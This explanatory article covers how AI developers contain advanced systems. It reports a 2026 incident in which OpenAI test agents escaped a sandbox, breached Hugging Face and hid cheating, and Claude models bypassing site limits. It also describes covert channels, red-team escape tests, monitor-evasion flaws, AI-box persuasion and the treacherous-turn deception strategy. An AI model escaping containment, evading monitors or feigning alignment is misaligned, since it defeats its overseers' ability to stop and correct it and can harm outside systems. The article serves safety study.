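# Containment of Advanced AI Systems: How Developers Anticipate and Prevent Loss of Control

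## What containment and loss of control mean

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill got out of an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and data. Nobody had told the agents to do this, and OpenAI later described the intrusion as an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the test.

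Containment is the set of measures that limit what an AI system can reach and do, whatever its aims, and that allow people to stop it. It exists to prevent loss of control, a situation in which an AI system acts outside anyone's effective control. The July case raises the questions of whether developers can contain such systems and whether they will foresee the danger in time. The two answers may differ, because a developer can know how to build a barrier and still leave it out if nobody on the staff expected the system to take the route it would have blocked.

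### Models, agents and scores

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. On its own, it takes in text or images and produces text or images. It becomes an agent when a developer gives it tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and lets it carry out many steps towards a goal with little supervision. The Indian Express' *Did OpenAI's AI agents go 'rogue'?* (2026) gives the examples of agents booking flights, making payments, and writing or deploying software. An agent's mistakes can take effect without a person acting on them, unlike a chatbot's wrong answers. Developers therefore often test agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it.

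Much of an agent's skill comes from reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a scoring program or a human judge grades each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) to make behaviour that earned a high grade more likely. Unless the designers separately check how the model earned the grade, training reinforces a shortcut just as much as an honest solution that earns the same grade.

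Reward hacking means earning a high score, in training or testing, in a way the designers did not intend. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made models better at convincing human graders that they were right, but did not make them right more often. The report also describes a related fault, goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns the wrong general lesson from its training. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place.

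This helps explain why an agent under test may go after things its testers never gave it. Suppose the test sets a problem that the agent cannot solve, or that nobody can. Training has favoured whatever raises the score, and the agent might raise it without a solution by getting the answer key, access to the scoring program, a password, or notes that another agent left behind. Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* reports that in July many agents treated their assigned problems as impossible and turned to the scoring system instead. Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* reports that about 30 to 40 per cent of the problems really were impossible as set.

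Commentators disagree about whether such an agent has goals in any serious sense. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* argues that training on task success instils goals at several levels, from finishing the job at hand to gaining capabilities that help with jobs in general. Paul Christiano, a co-inventor of a widely used training method and a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board, argued similarly in the lectures behind 80,000 Hours' *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) that training yields models that want high scores, and that penalties for cheating sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly. The essay in Social Europe disagrees, arguing that agents never originate a goal and that those in July broke out to serve an assigned one more perfectly. Bengio and colleagues, who keep to what testers can observe, report that attempts to train away the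 evasion of oversight have reduced it without ending it, and that penalties can leave a model producing outputs that slip past the monitor. This disagreement matters less for containment than it seems, because a barrier has to hold against the behaviour whichever view is right.

### How high to set the bar

Bengio and colleagues reserve "loss of control" for scenarios in which one or more AI systems are running "outside of anyone's control" and getting control back would be "either extremely costly or impossible". Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, adopts this wording because it confines the term to catastrophic dangers. An earlier version of the report, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), presented loss of control as a more distant prospect, describing "hypothetical future scenarios" with "no clear path to regaining control". The first version, the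 *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), cautioned that even an irreversible loss of control over some systems "is not necessarily catastrophic".

*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), which announced the panel's first thematic brief on 21 September, sets a lower bar for loss of control. The panel, made up of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, considers control lost when people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an AI system that acts autonomously. The panel had already released a Preliminary Report (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) on 1 July, ten days before the intrusion began, although press accounts have called the brief its first report. The Preliminary Report warned that there is no scientific guarantee that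 agents will obey their instructions, a warning highlighted in The Citizen's *UN report highlights opportunities, risks and governance dilemmas of AI*.

The UN wording depends mostly on the word "reliably" and doesn't mention cost or duration. By this standard, an operator who can stop an agent on some days but not on others has lost control, even if the episode ends at little cost.

The July case almost certainly does not count as loss of control by the safety report's standard, because OpenAI regained control and nothing known about the effort suggests that it was extremely costly. There is a good argument that it counts by the UN standard, though the UN panel does not make that claim. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, treats the incident as a warning of one possible route to loss of control. Stuart Russell,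 a computer scientist at Berkeley, went further, telling a conference in November 2026 that "significant loss of control events" were already happening, the Hindustan Times reported.

A US Senate bill of September 2025 defines loss of control far more broadly. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) summarizes the bill as covering systems that behave contrary to human instruction or operate beyond their intended scope. Read literally, that includes a chatbot that exceeds a word limit, which makes the definition too broad to identify the cases worth worrying about. A workable middle course is to define loss of control as an AI system acting outside anyone's effective control, and to call the loss partial when people regain control, as they have in every known incident so far.

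The safety report also predates the most important evidence, which emerged in the summer of 2026. When Bengio and colleagues published the report in February, they judged that existing systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control. The relevant abilities had appeared in rudimentary form in laboratories, but agents lost track of long tasks and could not combine several of these abilities over long periods in the real world. In September, Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel, said that three conditions had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory": a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The report's definition still holds, but its estimate of what agents could do is at least partly out of date.

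### Degrees and kinds of loss

Partial and lasting loss of control differ by degree, and several writers have tried to define the degrees. Gruetzemacher separates cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from cases where it would be impossible. People can plan how to recover from the first kind, but the second has to be prevented because no response could restore control.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, of the Institute for Security and Technology, propose a scale from level 0, with no warning signs anywhere, to level 5, at which control mechanisms have broken down and corrective measures no longer work. Level 1 covers signs that appear only in research or controlled evaluations; from level 2 up, signs also appear in systems in ordinary use. The July case does not fit this scale well, because it began in a controlled evaluation and ended in another company's live systems. In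 *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, the institute matched the case to two of its seven indicators, unauthorised resource acquisition and goal misgeneralisation, which identify the kind of failure but not its severity.

The definition of loss of control should also include time. The Eurasia Review op-ed *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* proposes that military users treat control as having failed for an operation if accountable people cannot prevent, interrupt or contain an AI system's unauthorised actions within the time the mission requires. This test doesn't require proof that the system meant to defy anyone, and it suits civilian developers just as well.

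An agent that escapes its sandbox still runs on the developer's machines, so shutting those down halts it, though programs it has planted elsewhere might keep running. If the agent copied its weights to a computer elsewhere, shutting down the developer's machines would stop only one copy. Bengio and colleagues count this kind of persistence among the abilities that a full loss of control would require. They found in February that models could not reliably complete key steps, such as passing the identity checks for renting cloud computing. In at least one laboratory study, though, a model copied what the experimenters had presented as its own code and weights to new servers.

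People can also cause loss of control on purpose, for instance by designing or instructing a system to undermine human control. Bengio and colleagues distinguish this from a system that undermines control because its own aims have gone wrong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international research agenda, adds the deliberate release of highly autonomous systems, as well as the passive case in which people gradually hand over control without any system working against them. The July incident was an accident rather than misuse, because no human directed the individual steps. Gruetzemacher uses "accidental" differently, for losses that arise from structure, such as many agents interacting faster than people can supervise, and contrasts it with "adversarial" loss, in which the system itself works to undermine control. The July case has elements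 of both, since hundreds of agents coordinated and some of them hid their cheating.

### Alignment and security

Alignment is how closely a system's aims and conduct match what its developers intend, and misalignment is the lack of it. An agent that cannot finish its task has a capability failure, while one that finishes it in a way people object to has an alignment failure. The Indian Express applied this distinction to the July case.

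Of Bengio's three conditions, alignment work addresses the AI system's goal, while containment addresses its environment and has to work even if alignment has failed. Few developers will volunteer to reduce the third, capability, because it is what they sell. Bengio and colleagues divide the environment into how critical the surrounding systems are, what channels the AI system has to the outside world, and what its operators have authorised it to do. An agent with access to cloud computing, for example, has opportunities to escape control that a customer-service chatbot lacks. Containment is persistently difficult because access and permissions also make an agent useful, and competition pushes companies to grant them before the safeguards are ready.

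Containment restricts what a model can access and do, while security against theft prevents outsiders from taking the model. A developer could protect its weights perfectly and still fail to confine its own agents. It could also confine its agents well but lose the weights to a spy, who would then run the model without any containment. Still, the two share many tools, as the events of July showed. The UN panel's immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. The panel was more worried about alignment, warning that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they did.

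### Three cases at the edge

In the first case, an agent finds an open internet connection that nobody told it to avoid and uses it to look up an answer. The developer intended a limit but never built one, so there was no containment for the agent to break. Whether control has failed depends on whether someone is watching and can cut the connection. Mistaken connections like this do happen. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which evaluators had connected models to the internet by mistake, according to the Hindustan Times. The Senate bill's wording would count the look-up alone as loss of control if it fell outside the intended scope. The other two definitions would not, and they seem right.

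In the July case, containment existed but failed when agents broke through a barrier to finish their task. This was a partial loss of control even though the agents were pursuing their assignment, because neither international definition mentions motive. The test is whether people could direct, constrain or stop the agents, and for a time nobody at OpenAI was in a position to. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) dates the intrusion to 11–13 July and OpenAI's detection of suspicious activity to 19 July. The incident was still well short of a takeover. On Christiano's comparison, the agents did not come to see humans as obstacles to overcome, and they lacked the ambition to take over fully.

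The hardest case is an agent that keeps to every technical limit but persuades a person with the proper authority to take a forbidden step for it. The logs show only permitted messages, and someone is formally in control throughout. It is fair to call this human control if the agent argued honestly and the person understood the consequences, but the control was nominal if the agent deceived them. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues accordingly list manipulation of operators as a warning sign, and count recruiting human help as one form of unauthorised resource acquisition.

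Eurasia Review describes something close to this in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. An agent with permitted internet access invented identities to win approval for malicious code in a public software project, and the human maintainer stopped it by refusing. Containment therefore has to treat people as a channel through which a system can act, and this channel will matter more as others close. Gruetzemacher draws on security research that aims to force even a superhuman system onto routes with a high risk of failure or detection, such as persuading people.

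### The developer's four tasks

To contain a system, a developer has to foresee, prevent, detect and respond to loss of control. Foreseeing means working out, before a model trains or runs, what it may be able and inclined to do and which parts of its environment could let it escape. Prevention means using that forecast to limit the system's access and permissions. Detection means noticing that the system has crossed a limit in time to act. Response means stopping the system, removing the cause, telling those affected and repairing the damage.

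Gruetzemacher's sequence is detection, verification, response and recovery, so it begins when a system is already out of control. He also uses "containment" more narrowly, to mean the emergency step of cutting off the computing, networks or power that a runaway system depends on. He reasons that lifting these restrictions before removing the threat puts responders back where they started, which applies at any scale.

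OpenAI concluded from the events of July that its security controls must be robust and independent of one another across prevention, detection and mitigation. All three depend on foresight. Staff block the routes they have thought of, set alarms for the conduct they expect and rehearse the emergencies they can imagine, so a threat they overlook at the start can pass through every later stage unnoticed. Detection can partly make up for this if alarms respond to anything unusual and not only to listed threats. A developer's own experience is a limited guide because, as the UN panel points out, no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern.

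## The barriers developers build around a model

Developers could make a model safer by making it less capable, but it would also be much less useful. Biological knowledge that helps people develop vaccines also helps them develop pathogens, and Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from an industry body of AI companies, warns that filtering out all such material would "severely degrade model usefulness". Developers can try to remove a dangerous skill after training, but modest retraining can bring it back. They therefore mostly leave the abilities in place and build barriers around the model.

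Every barrier depends on an expectation about how the model will behave, and a new model can behave differently. Earlier OpenAI models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of a sandbox. A newer one often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside the sandbox. OpenAI now tries to draw a "strict security boundary" around the resources an agent may use. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026) quotes OpenAI's requirement that the boundary hold "even when agents make sustained, sophisticated attempts to breach it".

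### Limits on what an agent can reach

Developers start by isolating the machine on which the agent works. Huxiu's *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026) describes how OpenAI runs the agent's programs in a container, a software enclosure that exposes only the files and processes the task needs. The container sits inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, so a program that escapes the container still doesn't control the physical server. These layers keep faulty or hostile code written by the model away from everything else the developer runs. They also make ordinary work slower to set up. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported in August that a significant number of research jobs were still on hold while engineers moved them to stricter isolation. The arrangement works only as long as the model cannot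 find a flaw in the isolating software, an assumption that becomes riskier as models get better at hacking.

Firewalls and access rules around the server restrict its network connections, so even an agent that has taken over the whole server should be unable to reach the internet or the company's other systems. These limits also cut the agent off from live information and online services. They depend on the developer knowing every connection that leads out. An anonymous security engineer at OpenAI said in September that this is hard because training needs many different resources and tools, and thousands of researchers build, change and test the environments. Any of those changes could accidentally open a path out.

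Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires, so that a mistake or a hijacked account can do less damage. In August OpenAI reported cutting back "standing privileges", permissions that stay in force even when nobody needs them. The drawback is that an agent with an unforeseen need has to stop and ask. Permissions also cover actions, but people usually care about an action's purpose. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that processes invoices, notices that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it to continue its work. The vendor and the amount may fall within its permissions, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked it to do.

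Developers can let an agent handle routine work, such as processing invoices, but require a person to approve any action with legal or lasting consequences. Reviewing requests takes time, and a person who has to approve hundreds a day will probably stop reading them closely. The safeguard also depends on the agent not deceiving the reviewer.

Developers also separate agents from one another so that they cannot pool what they have found or help each other hide it, as some agents did in July. Complete separation would rule out teamwork, which is one of the main reasons to use many agents. As a compromise, OpenAI lets authorised agents share specified resources and blocks all other contact. This works only if the designers know every resource that supposedly separate agents have in common.

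### Watching, stopping and locking

Monitoring gives people a chance to act before an agent's escape does much harm, though it blocks nothing by itself. In OpenAI's system, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated reviewers, which examine the model's reasoning and its use of tools. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

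OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. Before July, the company focused monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and left some tool-using runs unmonitored.

Some evidence suggests that the expanded system works. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI ran the records of the July incident through it. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This was an easy test because the engineers knew about the incident when they built the system. The breach of 20 September, when a model in training reached the internet, is better evidence because nobody had scripted it. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three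 minutes later.

Monitoring works best on a model whose reasoning is visible. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) calls this property monitorability and notes that a model is easier to catch if it writes down its intention to cheat. Monitoring also requires that the agent cannot tamper with the logs or take unrecorded actions.

An alarm is useful only if someone can shut the system down. Shutdown ends an incident but loses the work in progress. A false alarm leads to the same loss, so staff have a reason to hesitate. Shutdown works if people can act faster than the agent and the model is still running on machines they control.

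For that reason, developers also secure the model's weights. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* lists OpenAI's recommended measures, including encrypting unreleased weights in storage and in transit, requiring several people to approve sensitive actions, and restricting outbound connections. Anthropic adopted similar protection when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) notes that the extra safeguards included measures against the theft of weights.

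Encryption, transfer approvals and limits on outbound data guard a model's weights against outside thieves and against a model that tries to copy itself. Encryption alone isn't enough, because a computer normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model. Developers therefore also need the approvals and outbound limits, which slow down researchers who copy and modify models as part of their daily work. These two controls also depend on the model being unable to use an employee's credentials or persuade several employees to approve a transfer.

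### Training on a stored copy of the web

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October 2026, describes how the company combines these barriers. OpenAI trains its frontier models without access to the live internet. The models practise searching, browsing and using applications in an "offline world", a large collection of web material that OpenAI has saved and indexed. They get browsers, coding tools and control of a computer when a task requires them. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, agents may communicate only with other agents that are authorised, and they cannot access anything else.

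Huxiu points to one precedent, WebArena, an academic project that built working imitations of shopping sites, forums and other services so that researchers could test agents without involving real ones. An agent that misbehaves on a copied website harms only the copy. OpenAI has applied this approach to all its frontier reinforcement learning.

Network limits confine the models, and the offline copy makes those limits workable by giving the models something to practise on. The copy does not confine them on its own. OpenAI had already built its offline world by 20 September, when the model found a way out of it. The company then paused training, tightened its defences and resumed on 1 October.

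Anthropic had announced its own restrictions two weeks before OpenAI's post. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company has restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. The company has moved some public evaluations offline and dropped others. Dropping an evaluation also carries a safety risk, because the developer learns less about what its model can do.

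Anthropic acted after a review found its Claude models working around restrictions on live websites. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the company calls most of this behaviour persistence, meaning the model looked for a way around an obstacle when it could not finish the task as given. OpenAI had noticed the same trait in its own model. In one of Anthropic's cases, a model submitted a real government form because its practice copy had failed to load or it had closed the copy by accident. A practice copy of a website protects the real site only if the model cannot reach the real site when the copy is unavailable.

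Anthropic has also changed its web tools to detect and block unsafe behaviour. In a test, the new tools blocked every case the company had reported. This shows that Anthropic fixed the problems it knew about, but it's weak evidence that the tools will catch new ones. Anthropic warned that alignment training alone may not be enough and that several layers of safeguards are necessary.

### Attacking the boundary to test it

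During the September pause, OpenAI tested its defences by having teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents ran on the OpenAI models with the strongest hacking skills. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that the exercise used hundreds of billions of tokens.

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI says the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how it had configured its own services. The agents used these to escape sandboxes, move between systems, reach the live internet and communicate across barriers meant to keep them apart. OpenAI repaired its systems, tightened its network restrictions and told the makers of the affected software about the flaws.

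The tests heavily favoured the attacker, so their results do not measure how often a model would escape in ordinary training. Huxiu explains that OpenAI built replicas of its systems for the tests. In the tests of the outer network limits, researchers assumed that the sandbox had already failed and the agents had evaded monitoring, so they gave the agents full control of the host machine from the start. They also supplied source code, configuration details and documents about known weaknesses. In most of the tests of communication between agents, they gave the agents hints about how to communicate.

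To test whether an outer barrier holds after the inner one fails, a developer has to start with the inner one disabled. Some readers missed this purpose when they mocked OpenAI for acting surprised after giving the agents all the tools. Giving agents this much help also leaves a margin for later models, which may be able to work out for themselves what these agents were told.

OpenAI was somewhat reassured that the agents found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". That claim is narrow, since a route that takes some effort to exploit covertly could still exist. TechCentral.ie goes further, reporting that OpenAI's monitoring currently catches every attempt to get around security, though OpenAI concedes that more capable models may discover unknown weaknesses.

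On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported on a pilot review from earlier in the year. They found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, one of which could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told them it had since patched every vulnerability affecting the safeguards it has in use, but they have not verified the fixes.

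OpenAI now treats this kind of attack as routine. In the statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the company said it had reserved substantial computing power for continuous red-teaming and included the results in the safety cases it uses to decide whether training may proceed. In November OpenAI announced that Cathedral, an outside security firm, would join the next round. Cathedral's researchers will bring their own expertise but use OpenAI's models, so they could still miss a weakness that those models tend not to detect.

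### When several barriers fail at once

All of this practice relies on defence in depth, the use of several barriers so that one failure does not cause a breach. Suppose an agent has to get past three barriers and each fails once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, all three would fail together once in 100 × 100 × 100 attempts, or once in a million. Over 10,000 attempts, the chance of at least one breach would be 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 1%.

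Now suppose all three barriers rely on the same software, and once in 1,000 attempts an agent hits a flaw in it that opens all of them. This is a common-cause failure. The joint failure rate becomes roughly 0.001 + 0.000001, about a thousand times what it was. Over 10,000 attempts, the developer should expect about ten breaches, and the chance of having none is about 1 in 22,000.

| Arrangement | Joint failures per attempt | Attempts | Chance of at least one breach |
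|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent barriers | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10,000 | About 1% |
| Three barriers with a shared flaw | About 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | Over 99.99% |
| Four barriers with the same shared flaw | About 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | Over 99.99% |
| Three barriers, with the shared flaw 100 times rarer | About 1 in 91,000 | 10,000 | About 10% |
| Three barriers with the original shared flaw, but staff stop the agent early | About 1 in 1,000 | 10 | About 1% |

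A fourth barrier adds almost no protection if it has the same flaw as the other three. The developer can reduce the risk much more by finding the flaw and making it rarer, or by noticing the agent's attempts and stopping them. If staff halt the agent after ten tries, the risk falls back to about 1% even though the flaw remains. This is the best argument for using a fifth of the computing power for monitoring, provided that the shared flaw does not also disable the monitors.

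The example treats each attempt as independent, which understates the risk. A real configuration error remains until someone fixes it, so an agent that finds one can use it again and, if it can communicate, tell other agents about it.

OpenAI's tests turned up what looks like a case of barriers sharing a weakness. The company had cut most of its research systems' outside connections but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. Business Standard quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents "found vulnerabilities in almost every one of these services", which gave them limited forms of internet access. The connections that monitoring needed for logs and permissions needed for authentication therefore also weakened a third barrier, the network limit.

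Developers can look for such connections between barriers. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing safeguards separately and together, because parts that work alone can create a weakness when combined. In August, OpenAI reported that it had removed shared services that might be vulnerable and designed its network controls so that a single compromise would not be enough to reach the internet.

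A newer dependency between barriers may be harder to remove. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. If a defending model is trained similarly to the model it guards against, the two may well share blind spots, which would make the barriers less independent than they look.

### The cost of isolation

To remove any risk from external connections, a developer could air-gap its data centres, which means physically disconnecting them. Research teams would then have to work at the sites, in Iowa or elsewhere. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, doubted that the added security would justify the expense and operational burden, especially for a company that took this step alone while its competitors carried on as before.

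OpenAI has not adopted complete isolation, which it calls unfeasible for now because some monitoring and testing still needs external connections. Its approach avoids most of the expense Adler describes but lacks the protection of a true air gap. Even so, OpenAI says its security work has brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The anonymous OpenAI engineer, who was tired of being told simply to unplug the models, called sandboxing harder than it sounds but tractable.

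A deeper objection is that useful agents must eventually work with real accounts and systems. OpenAI sells agents that browse the web and operate applications for their users, and no stored copy can replace a customer's bank or inbox. OpenAI accepts this in its plan. During training, when it is least sure of a model's alignment, it depends more heavily on sandboxing and monitoring. As employees and then the public begin to use the model, the model gains access, and OpenAI relies more on alignment and on controls on the wider system. Yet OpenAI also says it cannot fully rely on alignment to prevent harm at the research stage. A safety review before each move is meant to establish that the model has improved enough for the next stage.

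The objection is strong against permanent isolation but much weaker against isolation during training, which OpenAI says doesn't require live access. Both companies describe their restrictions as temporary. OpenAI will keep its models offline in training until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget notes that OpenAI has not said what those safeguards would look like.

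## Theoretical work on whether a capable system can be contained

Computer scientists studied how to confine untrusted programs long before AI systems needed containment. In the early 1970s, many users shared one large computer, and they often ran programs that other people had written and still owned. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how to stop such a program from passing a user's data to the program's owner.

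When a customer runs a rented program on his private accounts, the program's owner has to receive a copy of the bill, so the program could encode some of the data in the amount charged. A restricted form of bill would cut this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but closing it completely would be much harder. The program could also vary how heavily it uses the machine, and a second program on the same machine could detect the pattern from changes in performance. This signal may be very slow, but a suitable code would get a message through reliably as long as the first program had any effect on performance.

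Lampson called paths like this one, which were not designed to carry information, "covert channels". He distinguished them from legitimate channels, such as the bill, and from storage that one program can write and another can read. Total isolation would close all three kinds of channel, but he called it "quite impractical" because even a routine request to the operating system can leak something. He proposed that the customer decide in advance what the program may send through the bill and the covert channels, and that the operating system enforce that decision, slowing the program down if necessary. A customer who found this too expensive could accept some leakage and limit its rate.

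This approach is attractive for AI because the customer imposes the limits from outside, without having to understand the program or predict what it will do. Its weakness is that somebody must first list every channel. Lampson thought the number of channels was finite but doubted that any rigorous method could find them all in a system of even moderate complexity. His own list contained those he could think of. OpenAI ran into the same difficulty in September 2026, when its test agents found ways to communicate across barriers meant to keep them apart.

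### Useful answers are a way out

Lampson's program needed an accomplice outside who knew where to look for the message, but an AI system may not, because it can influence whoever reads its output. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, argued in 1993 that confinement would fail for this reason. He reasoned that a prisoner who thought a million times faster than his keepers would eventually give them helpful advice that also set him free.

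In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers considered the strictest possible form of containment, which he called a leakproof singularity. People would create an advanced AI inside a simulated world and let no information pass in or out, so the system could neither learn about them nor affect them. But a completely leakproof system would be useless to its builders, because they would gain nothing from the simulation without observing it, and observing it lets information out.

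Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined a looser arrangement in *Thinking inside the box* (2012). Their "Oracle AI" acts on the world only by answering questions, but they found even this narrow kind of system hard to control. Stuart Russell later pointed out that an oracle would still have reasons to escape, because it could then get more computing power and perhaps control which questions people asked it. Bostrom suggested building several slightly different oracles and releasing an answer only if they all agreed. This helps if one oracle has an agenda of its own, but much less if similar training has given them all the same fault (a common-cause failure).

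Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, proposed in 2012 to narrow the channel further by allowing only yes-or-no answers. Each answer then carries at most one bit. Twenty answers can distinguish about a million possibilities (2^20), which is far too little information to smuggle out a working program. But even a one-bit answer can have large consequences. If a health ministry asks whether a new vaccine is safe, the answer may determine whether millions of people receive it.

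This difficulty applies to any system that gives useful answers. An answer is useful only if it can change what somebody does, so a system that chooses the answer can influence that person. Restricting what the system can output reduces its usefulness as well as the risk. Developers can partly avoid this tradeoff by asking for things they can check, such as a mathematical proof. A false proof fails the check, so the system can influence people only by choosing which correct proofs to supply or withhold. Few of the things customers want from AI are so easy to check. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) quotes Yampolskiy's conclusion that people should never let an AI out of its box under any circumstances.

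### The AI-box role-plays

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, began testing many people's belief that they could refuse to release an AI, whatever it said. He used a game in which he played an AI in a box and another person played its gatekeeper. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* summarises the rules. The players exchange text messages for two hours, and the gatekeeper wins by never typing the phrase that releases the AI. The AI player may not bribe or threaten the gatekeeper outside the fiction of the game, and a release counts only if the gatekeeper grants it knowingly and voluntarily.

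Yudkowsky played five games as the AI, winning the first three and losing the last two. The stakes were $10 and $20 in the first two games and far higher in the other three. He has kept the conversations secret, so nobody outside the games can judge what persuaded the gatekeepers or whether it would work on anyone else. Other people have also won as the AI, as Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) note in *The AGI Containment Problem*.

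Five games show very little about how often such persuasion would succeed. They were far from a random sample, because the gatekeepers volunteered and Yudkowsky did all the persuading and stopped after two losses. Even in a random sample, three wins in five would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95% (the standard 95% confidence interval). The gatekeeper who lost the third game later wrote that he had been indifferent to the money and had wanted to see Yudkowsky's methods. He still supports boxing AI systems. Both of Yudkowsky's losses came at higher stakes, which suggests that gatekeepers hold out better when they have something to lose, but two games are too few to establish that.

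If the players reported them honestly, the games show that a person using only text can sometimes talk another into a release that the rules let them refuse. Persuading a real gatekeeper could be harder, because he would have much more to lose. It could also be easier, because a real system might offer something he badly wants, such as a treatment for a sick child, and might get many attempts. If each conversation carried a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent conversations would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Developers can lower this chance by allowing fewer conversations or by requiring several people to agree to a release, but both measures make the system less convenient to use.

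### Bostrom's four controls and the treacherous turn

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) organized these ideas into a classification that later writers have used widely. It separates motivation selection, which shapes what a system wants and corresponds roughly to alignment, from capability control, which limits what the system can do. Alfonseca and colleagues list the four forms of capability control as boxing, incentives, stunting and tripwires.

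Boxing restricts the system's physical and informational contact with the world. Present-day sandboxes and network limits are forms of boxing, which involves a trade-off between safety and usefulness. Incentive methods make the system depend on a reward that people control. However, the system might not trust people to notice that it has done the job or to give it the reward. Taking control of the reward could then look safer than earning it, a problem closely related to reward hacking.

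Stunting means giving the system inferior hardware or data. A developer that does this gives up some of the performance it hoped to sell, and a competitor may not do the same. Tripwires shut the system down automatically if it shows signs of becoming too dangerous. They work only if the designers know which signs to look for and the system shows those signs.

Bostrom's idea of the treacherous turn explains why a capable system might not stay contained. In this scenario, a system has aims its developers would reject, and it understands that they will retrain it or shut it down if they find out. While it is weak, its best course is to behave well. This makes the developers more confident, so they give it more access. Once it is strong enough that they cannot stop it, it no longer benefits from behaving well and begins to pursue the aims it had all along.

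This limits what developers can learn from watching a contained system. Suppose they think a new system is 90% likely to be well aligned, and they give it ten independent tests that an aligned system always passes. If a misaligned system that made no effort to hide would pass each test half the time, ten passes would raise their confidence from 90% to about 99.99%. But a misaligned system that is waiting for an opportunity to misbehave would also pass every test. If that is the kind of misalignment they fear, ten passes are no evidence of alignment, and their confidence should stay at 90%.

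The argument requires a system that has aims beyond its current task, understands its situation, hides its intentions consistently and judges correctly when it is strong enough to act. A system that overestimates its strength will act too early and reveal itself. The agents in July 2026 broke out while people could still stop them, which a patient system would have avoided, although some of them hid their cheating. Researchers disagree about how often weak systems will reveal themselves in this way.

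### What a container has to do

Babcock and colleagues turned from these general arguments to the engineering problem of containing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with roughly the breadth of human ability, while its developers are still testing it. They noted that "the tests that would reveal whether testing is safe are not necessarily safe themselves," because a dangerous system might do harm while developers are testing whether it is dangerous.

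The paper's example is a system trained only to get the highest possible score at Super Mario Brothers. Such a system treats bugs as part of the game, just like running and jumping. It uses them to reach scores that are impossible in normal play, then finds further flaws that let it run its own code on the server. From there it may discover the internet and other Mario games with low scores. The paper also predicts that many systems that know they are being tested will have an incentive to pass, to take control of the test environment and to find security flaws that help them do so. This is a good outline of what OpenAI's agents did ten years later, in July 2026.

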